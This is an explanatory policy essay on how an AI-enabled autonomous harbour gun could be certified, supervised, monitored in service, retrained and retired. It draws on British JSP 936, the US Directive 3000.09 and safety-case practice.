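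The evidence favours those who doubt that a supervisor can reliably veto a shot at the last second. Cummings drew a similar conclusion and proposed certifying the weapon's own performance. The gun should therefore have to meet its limit for firing on harmless craft without a supervisor, and the certifier should credit the supervisor only with what unannounced trials have shown. The navy should still employ a supervisor, who may notice a sailing race that nobody planned for or a gun that keeps firing at a wreck. If a weapon cannot meet its limit alone, a person should have to approve each shot, with enough time and information to refuse. If there is too little time for that, a supervisor will not have enough time to use a stop button either.

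### What to certify about people

Even a gun that passes without a supervisor depends on human skill, so "operate safely" remains necessary. Three groups need examining:

| Who | What they must be able to do | How to examine them |
|---|---|---|
| The officer who sets the limits and switches the gun on | Predict how the gun will behave in tonight's traffic and weather | Give them scenarios with missing or misleading information, including some where the gun should stay off |
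| The supervisor | Recognise a craft from the raw picture and stop the gun in time | Stage unannounced trials during ordinary watches |
| The maintainer | Realign the sensors and barrel, install the right version of the model, and check that the stop works | Hide faults for them to find before the gun goes live |

Hawley and colleagues advise against certifying people task by task. A trainee could pass every task in order and still have no idea how to fight an air battle, so the examination should cover the whole job. They cite one estimate that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, and another of 10,000 hours. Practice must include expert feedback, and the Defense Science Board wanted it to include surprises.

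Supervisors get almost none of this experience on ordinary watches at the harbour. About 100 fast, harmless craft enter the zone each year, and each takes 34 to 45 seconds to reach the 300-metre line. That adds up to roughly an hour a year, divided among all of them. They will have to learn in a simulator, and the navy will have to keep them in the job long enough to become good at it. Hawley found that the Army's routine postings moved Patriot crews on too soon.

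People supervising autonomous boats face the same difficulty. Two people had to be aboard APAC24 to cover its emergency stop, and Baker and Balfour doubt that people who only supervise like this can intervene as well as an ordinary crew. They cite research in which supervising instead of operating increased risk, because people behaved differently, became complacent and got less practice. They also mention an American vessel that travelled 4,421 nautical miles, 98 per cent of it autonomously, with six crew aboard. On a voyage like that, the crew has little chance to practise the skills it would need in an emergency.

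### Advance control directives

If people decide badly in 16 seconds, they could make more of the decisions beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would write it before deploying an autonomous system, with help from lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. It would state what missions the system may carry out and where, what risks the commander accepts, who is responsible for each function, and what records the system must keep.

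The planning matters as much as the document. The commander would rehearse fast engagements in slow motion. The harbour gun's 34 seconds might take an hour, with pauses to ask why the gun had selected one boat and not another. Rehearsals of slow operations, such as a long underwater patrol, would run faster than real time to hold the commander's attention. Devitt would also test commanders on skills such as reasoning about probabilities.

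The gun's certificate and the officer's authorisation for each watch already contain much of what Devitt lists. A directive would add decisions about particular events, such as whether to leave the gun on while the fishing fleet comes home, or what to do when a lifeboat launches. It would also record what the commander knew. Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information cannot be morally responsible for the result, so the developers' list of the model's known weaknesses should be attached to the directive. An inquiry might blame the supervisor for missing a mistake that nobody could have caught in the time available. Devitt says that people are not responsible for a system's decisions if the system has reduced their role and so left them unaware of the situation and unable to act.

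Devitt acknowledges that medicine's experience with patients' directives is a warning. After more than forty years, there is a good deal of evidence that these directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, partly because conditions near the end of life change quickly and no conversation covers every possibility. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change its mind. That is true of the harbour gun, but a weapon's directives also have to withstand an enemy who studies them for gaps, a problem patients do not face.

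A directive also works only if something can detect the situation it describes. "Hand over to the sentries from 5 p.m. until the fleet is in" needs a clock and a lookout. "Hold fire if anyone may be aboard" depends on the same trained model as before, so writing it down in advance clarifies the commander's intention but does not make the gun safer. Before relying on a directive, the commander should test it in simulation on events chosen by someone who did not help write it.

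## Who signs the certificate, and what ends it

By the time the navy is ready to arm the harbour gun, it has a legal review, hazard logs, a record of the training data, thousands of trial results and a crew that has passed its examinations. None of these shows by itself that the gun is safe enough. Someone has to combine them into one argument, and someone independent has to check it. A duty holder then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

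### Claims, reasons, evidence and doubts

Safety cases in British defence often argue in three parts that the safety requirements are right, that the design meets them, and that the system stays safe in operation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that autonomy can make each part harder to argue. It may be impossible to show that the system meets a requirement, confidence in the design may be low, and there may be no operator to carry out the precautions.

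Each claim needs evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. It also needs a list of known doubts, which engineers call defeaters. The main branches for the harbour gun might look like this:

| Claim | Reason | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong about no more than 1 in 5,000 fast harmless craft | Future traffic will resemble the test traffic | 15,000 trials without a mistake | Wartime traffic may be different |
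| The speed check spares craft doing less than 30 knots | The radar does not depend on the camera | Radar trials, and tests of all 64 combinations of the monitor's conditions | The radar may confuse two craft that are close together |
| Rounds and explosions do not hit people nearby | The gun holds fire unless the area is clear | Live firing on a range, and steel stops on the mount | The sensors may miss a swimmer |
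| The gun stops 19 out of 20 hostile boats | The replicas in the trials behave like real attackers | 59 successes in a row | The enemy may disguise its boats |
| Officers switch the gun on only within its limits | Their training covers when to leave it off | Unannounced scenarios | An officer under attack may take more risks |

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram with a standard symbol for each element. According to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), setting the argument out openly lets readers judge how confident to be in each part. But a neat diagram can make a poor argument look sound, so an assessor should spend more time on the reasons than on the layout.

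Developers can answer a doubt with more evidence, or the navy can avoid it with an operating limit, such as closing the zone to swimmers during alerts. If neither is possible, the duty holder has to accept the doubt in writing. If a case lists no open doubts, probably nobody looked for them.

### Where an assessor should press

Only about 100 fast harmless craft enter the zone each year, so one harbour would need 150 years to supply enough for the 15,000 trials. Most of the trials must therefore have used staged craft or recordings from elsewhere. The assessor should first ask how many different boats and riders took part, and whether every trial used the same version of the model.

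The next weak point is that one claim depends on another. The figure of 1 in 5,000 is enough only if the speed check leaves the model no more than 100 harmless craft a year to judge. Suppose the radar mistakenly gives 1 in 100 of the 1,900 slow craft the speed of a faster boat alongside. The model then has to judge 119 harmless craft a year, and the gun fires on one about every 42 years instead of every 50. The gun no longer meets the terms of its certificate, even though the model has met its target and the speed check is right for 99 per cent of slow craft.

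Some claims may be missing. For example, the table has no separate limit for the risk to a jet-ski rider who crosses the zone every week.

All five claims have to be true. If an assessor thinks that each is 95 per cent likely, the chance that they all hold is about 77 per cent if they are independent, and could be as low as 75 per cent if they are not. Assessors may also disagree. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops about certifying autonomous machinery, identifies as a problem the lack of objective criteria for accepting a case. Assessors can partly remedy this by writing down, before they read the supplier's argument, what would make them refuse the certificate.

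### Who decides in Britain

The main British policy is JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires every use of AI to have a rating for ethical risk, which includes physical harm. The rating determines who must approve the project:

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
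| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project |

The rating describes the risk that remains when the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". The decision on the harbour gun could therefore go to too junior an official, because its monitor and crew would make the remaining risk look small. The assessor should ask what the rating would be if the monitor failed. JSP 936 does give AI in weapons special attention, and the ministry's AI policy unit must be told about any project risky enough to go to the top of the department.

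British policy also requires "meaningful human control", in whatever form suits the context. For each agreed use, the project has to state where people exercise that control and who is ultimately responsible. Control by the officer who sets the gun's limits and switches it on may be enough, but the certificate has to include the reasons.

Each defence organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have suitable checks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) reports that all of them had nominated one. When a system moves from development into service, the officer in the receiving organisation must "understand and accept the risk" of using it, but the duty holder still owns the risk to life under the ordinary safety rules. Two people could accept risk from the same gun, and each might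 expect the other to stop its use. The certificate should name who has the final decision.

JSP 936 applies to weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and specialist regulators add their own guidance. A Military Aviation Authority notice covers applicants who cannot comply because no suitable AI standard exists. They can argue from the regulator's basic principles, support the argument with trials and analysis, and keep looking for evidence against it once the aircraft is in service. For certified aircraft, they should agree this approach with the regulator in a formal review item. This is a good model for the harbour gun because it allows progress without relying on a standard that doesn't exist. But the notice applies to AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, so it doesn't show how to judge a choice of target.

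The ministry calls JSP 936 an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development in 2024. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas in which the policy is hard to put into practice, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises their paper as finding that the policy is a sound foundation but still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. Their findings come from interpreting the policy's requirements, so they show where a project is likely to struggle but not how often projects fail. The Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects.

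A project can satisfy JSP 936 without anyone certifying that the weapon's own choices are good enough. The policy requires performance targets for the AI, evidence that the AI meets them, and approval of the project's ethical risk. It doesn't set a minimum standard for decisions to fire at people or objects, or create an authority to license a weapon to choose targets.

### Who decides in the United States

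The US Department of Defense sets American policy in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

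The harbour gun would probably be exempt from the full review. The directive exempts weapons that defend an occupied installation against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets. The gun has a supervisor, guards a base with sailors in it and fires only at uncrewed boats. Officials would still have to record the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding, and the testing rules would still apply. The gun would need the full review if the navy removed the supervisor or added crewed speedboats to the target list, as would a munition that hunts armed men in a town.

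The exemption depends on how people use the weapon, so a gun that follows written rules and a gun with a trained model both qualify. This sensibly separates weapons that attack people from weapons that attack machines, but it means that the three officials might never examine a model that could mistake a jet ski for an explosive boat.

It is hard to tell how demanding the review is. Breaking Defense reported that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it, and that an urgent military need could justify a waiver. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), campaigners asked an official in January 2023 whether any weapons had undergone review, and he said he could not comment on individual weapons. Lawfare describes confusion inside the Pentagon before the 2023 revision, when some leaders treated the review as a barrier to building autonomous weapons at all.

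The directive may also be about to change. In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period had ended by late October, so anyone preparing a certificate should check whether a newer version has replaced the 2023 text.

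In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work at the Pentagon, attribute this year's rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic partly to a difference in terms. Anthropic's term was "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's was "autonomous weapon systems". They also attribute to this confusion the dozens of pages of detailed rules on such weapons and military AI in the Senate's draft defence bill. They would ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. For a certificate, the label matters less than a description of what the weapon may select and who can stop it.

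The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and field these weapons faster. In the summer it created a single manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In November Hegseth issued a memo to reform the slow approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons defend bases against machines, so they may also qualify for the exemption from senior review. Another memo sets deadlines for a new autonomous warfare command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Faster approvals leave testers less time to collect evidence, though the evidence need not be weaker.

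The senior approval is the closest thing either country has to a certificate for how a weapon behaves. It covers particular algorithms, missions, surroundings and targets, and a substantial change to any of them requires a new review. But "sufficient confidence" is not a measurable standard, and outsiders cannot see the results. Until either country creates a proper certificate, the best substitute is a statement, signed by an independent assessor, that the evidence supports each claim. The duty holder should sign separately to accept the risk.

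### Independence and secrecy

The developer wants to sell the gun, the programme manager wants to finish on time, and the commander wants protection from explosive boats. All three have useful knowledge, but none should decide whether the evidence is good enough. The assessor therefore needs to be independent of the navy's users as well as the supplier.

JSP 936 requires separate data for verification, and a separate team uses that data to check the model. For large or risky projects, it says only that there "should" be an independent check on ethics. The ethics manager can also hold another post, such as safety manager, if competent and sufficiently independent. The navy should treat independent assessment of a weapon as compulsory.

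Finding assessors may be difficult. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) finds that British defence lacks the staff and facilities to assure AI at scale by itself. Outside companies could help, but one that hopes to work for the supplier next year has a reason to be lenient. A regulator, not the programme manager, should therefore choose the assessor and control the payment.

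Suppliers often want to keep their methods secret. Participants in the workshops on autonomous machinery considered dividing a safety case into modules and hiding the contents of some, but they recognised a basic conflict between protecting trade secrets and showing that a system is safe. For a weapon, the assessor should have the security clearance needed to see everything, and should refuse to sign if the supplier withholds the training data or records of failed trials.

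The navy can't publish everything, because an enemy would use a list of the model's weaknesses to defeat the gun. But it could publish the kind of target, the general operating limits, the permitted error rate, the number of wrongful engagements and the name of the assessing body, because none of these would show an attacker how to disguise a boat.

### Who answers for a wrongful engagement?

If the gun kills a jet-ski rider during an alert and the duty holder relied on a valid certificate, the state is still responsible under international law for any violation by its armed forces. For the people involved, the certificate is evidence that they acted reasonably, but its value depends on what they knew. A duty holder who had heard that the model missed riders in heavy spray could not defend themselves with a certificate that left this out.

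JSP 936 says that an AI system's behaviour "is not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder". The people in charge must name someone responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the data. An inquiry could then follow the cause to the right person:

| What the inquiry finds | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The supplier left failed trials out of its report | The supplier, and the assessor if the full records would have revealed it |
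| Labels in the training data marked riders as equipment | The person named as responsible for the data |
| Technicians installed an untested version of the model | Whoever authorised the installation |
| The officer widened the zone without approval | The officer |
| The duty holder ignored repeated near misses | The duty holder |
| Everyone did their job, and this was the rare mistake that the certificate allows | The state, which accepted the risk and should compensate the family |

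The last case troubles many people because nobody has done anything that deserves punishment. Certifying any error rate above zero means accepting such cases, as in civil aviation. But the duty holder still has to answer for the choice of rate, and should be able to explain to the rider's family why the navy accepted one such death every fifty years and what it did to lower that rate.

Armed forces have little settled procedure for this. In July 2026 The Cove, an Australian Army website, published an article on command responsibility with five draft procedures for units, because formal doctrine had not yet provided them. The navy should at least agree on the list of responsible people before it arms the gun, because after a death each of them will have a reason to blame someone else.

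### Watching the gun in service

Assurance work continues after the certificate is signed. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence, divides the process into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. The last stage often gets the least funding, because the programme has already delivered the weapon.

Waiting for a wrongful engagement would be a bad way to find out that the gun has become dangerous. Even at ten times its permitted rate, the gun would make only one wrongful engagement every five years, and somebody would probably have died before the navy noticed.

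Near misses appear much sooner. The most useful kind is a request to fire at a slow harmless craft, which the monitor blocks because of the speed check. There are 1,900 such craft a year. If the model is wrong about 1 in 5,000 of them, as with fast craft, the monitor should block about 0.38 of these requests a year, or two every five years or so. The navy can work out how often chance alone would produce more:

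| Blocked requests in a year | If the model is at its limit | If the model is ten times worse | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 6% of years | 89% of years | Investigate |
| Three or more | 0.7% of years | 73% of years | Suspend |

A good model would therefore rarely be suspended, while a very bad one would probably be suspended within a year. For this to work, the navy has to keep the model running all year, with the trigger disconnected except during alerts. The method also assumes a model that gets worse at judging slow craft is getting worse at judging fast ones. That is likely if the cause is a dirty camera lens, but less likely if it is a new kind of jet ski.

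The gun should make these records automatically, since people who fear blame may not report a near miss. For every request to fire, it should save the pictures and radar data, the model's version and output, the monitor's response, and what the supervisor did. After a real engagement, the navy should search the wreck as soon as it is safe to find out whether anyone was aboard.

JSP 936 requires people to monitor both the AI's performance and its surroundings at an "appropriate" rate. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that a model can test well and fail six months later, and that the ministry has yet to turn these duties into specific contract terms. The gun's certificate should therefore set its own intervals:

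| Sign that the evidence no longer applies | When to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility falls below two kilometres | Continuously | The monitor cuts the trigger |
| The camera or barrel is out of line | Every watch | Technicians realign it before anyone rearms the gun |
| The model's confidence scores shift | Every week | Look for a dirty lens, new lights on the quay or unfamiliar craft |
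| The mix of harmless craft changes | Every month | Film the new traffic and test the model on it |
| The enemy has a new boat or disguise | Whenever intelligence arrives | Test the gun against a replica |

The American directive also requires monitoring for changes that call for more tests. It makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for the standards for data collected after weapons are fielded, so the office's loss of staff affects weapons already in service as well as new ones.

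### Changing the model

A model retrained to recognise a new type of explosive boat might start to confuse it with a fishing boat that the old model had always recognised. JSP 936 therefore requires tests of the old behaviour as well as the new. It also requires fresh evidence after other substantial changes, such as a new processor.

The navy should keep a sealed set of recordings for this purpose. The set becomes less useful each time developers learn which recordings a model failed on. A new set of 15,000 fast harmless craft would take three years to record, because even fifty harbours together get only about 5,000 a year.

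Medical devices are a working precedent for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer in the United States can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration along with a device that uses AI. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the regulator authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

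A plan for the harbour gun could allow developers to retrain the model on new pictures of permitted targets. Each new version would have to pass the sealed test, then run for a month alongside the old one without being connected to the trigger. New types of target, a different camera or a looser rule for holding fire would fall outside the plan and need a new certificate and legal review.

The comparison is imperfect because diseases don't change their appearance to deceive a scanner within days of an update. If the enemy introduces a boat the model cannot recognise, the navy will want a new version immediately, but it can use the sentries until the tests are complete. A commander who installs the new version early is acting outside the certificate, and the record should show who made that decision and why.

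### Suspension, expiry and disposal

JSP 936 requires people to halt an AI system safely if severe harm is happening or significant harm is imminent. A system in service that behaves outside acceptable bounds must stay out of use until the right level of management has reviewed it. For the harbour gun, the duty holder should turn this into specific triggers:

1. The gun fires at anything its certificate does not allow, or the barrel moves without a command.
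2. The monitor blocks three mistaken requests in a year.
3. The installed model is not the version that the testers examined.
4. Someone discovers that evidence in the safety case was false or incomplete.
5. The supplier reports a relevant fault in another customer's gun.
6. Too few trained sentries are available to take over.

Anyone on watch should be able to disarm the gun, but only the duty holder should be able to lift a suspension, and only after the assessor has confirmed that the cause is understood and the remedy works.

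California's rules for driverless cars show why it is useful to grant permission in stages. The state issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so the state could stop its driverless operation without ending all work on the cars. The navy could similarly return the gun to a mode in which an operator approves every shot, if the fault is in the model and not in the barrel or trigger.

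The certificate should also expire on a fixed date, even if nothing goes wrong. Two years would be a sensible term, since the ministry's safety manual, JSP 815, already says that users of military equipment should review its safety case at least that often. Renewal should require reviewing the traffic, the enemy and the near misses again, because two years without an incident may mean only that no hostile boats came.

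JSP 936 applies until a system's disposal but doesn't explain how to dispose of a trained model. Scrapping the gun may leave copies of the model on test computers, at the supplier and in the other harbours. The navy should keep a list of every copy and delete those it no longer needs. It should archive one securely with the data and firing records, so that investigators can rerun an engagement years later. A model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification, so the supplier cannot simply keep it for another customer.

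Someone will eventually want to put the gun's model into a new weapon, such as a patrol boat. JSP 936 requires the new risk owner to have enough information about the model's assumptions and known weaknesses to understand the risk. The gun's trials would provide little evidence for the boat, because the boat's camera rolls with the waves and records the harbour from a different height. The navy should cancel the gun's certificate when it retires the gun, so that nobody can present it as evidence for the boat.
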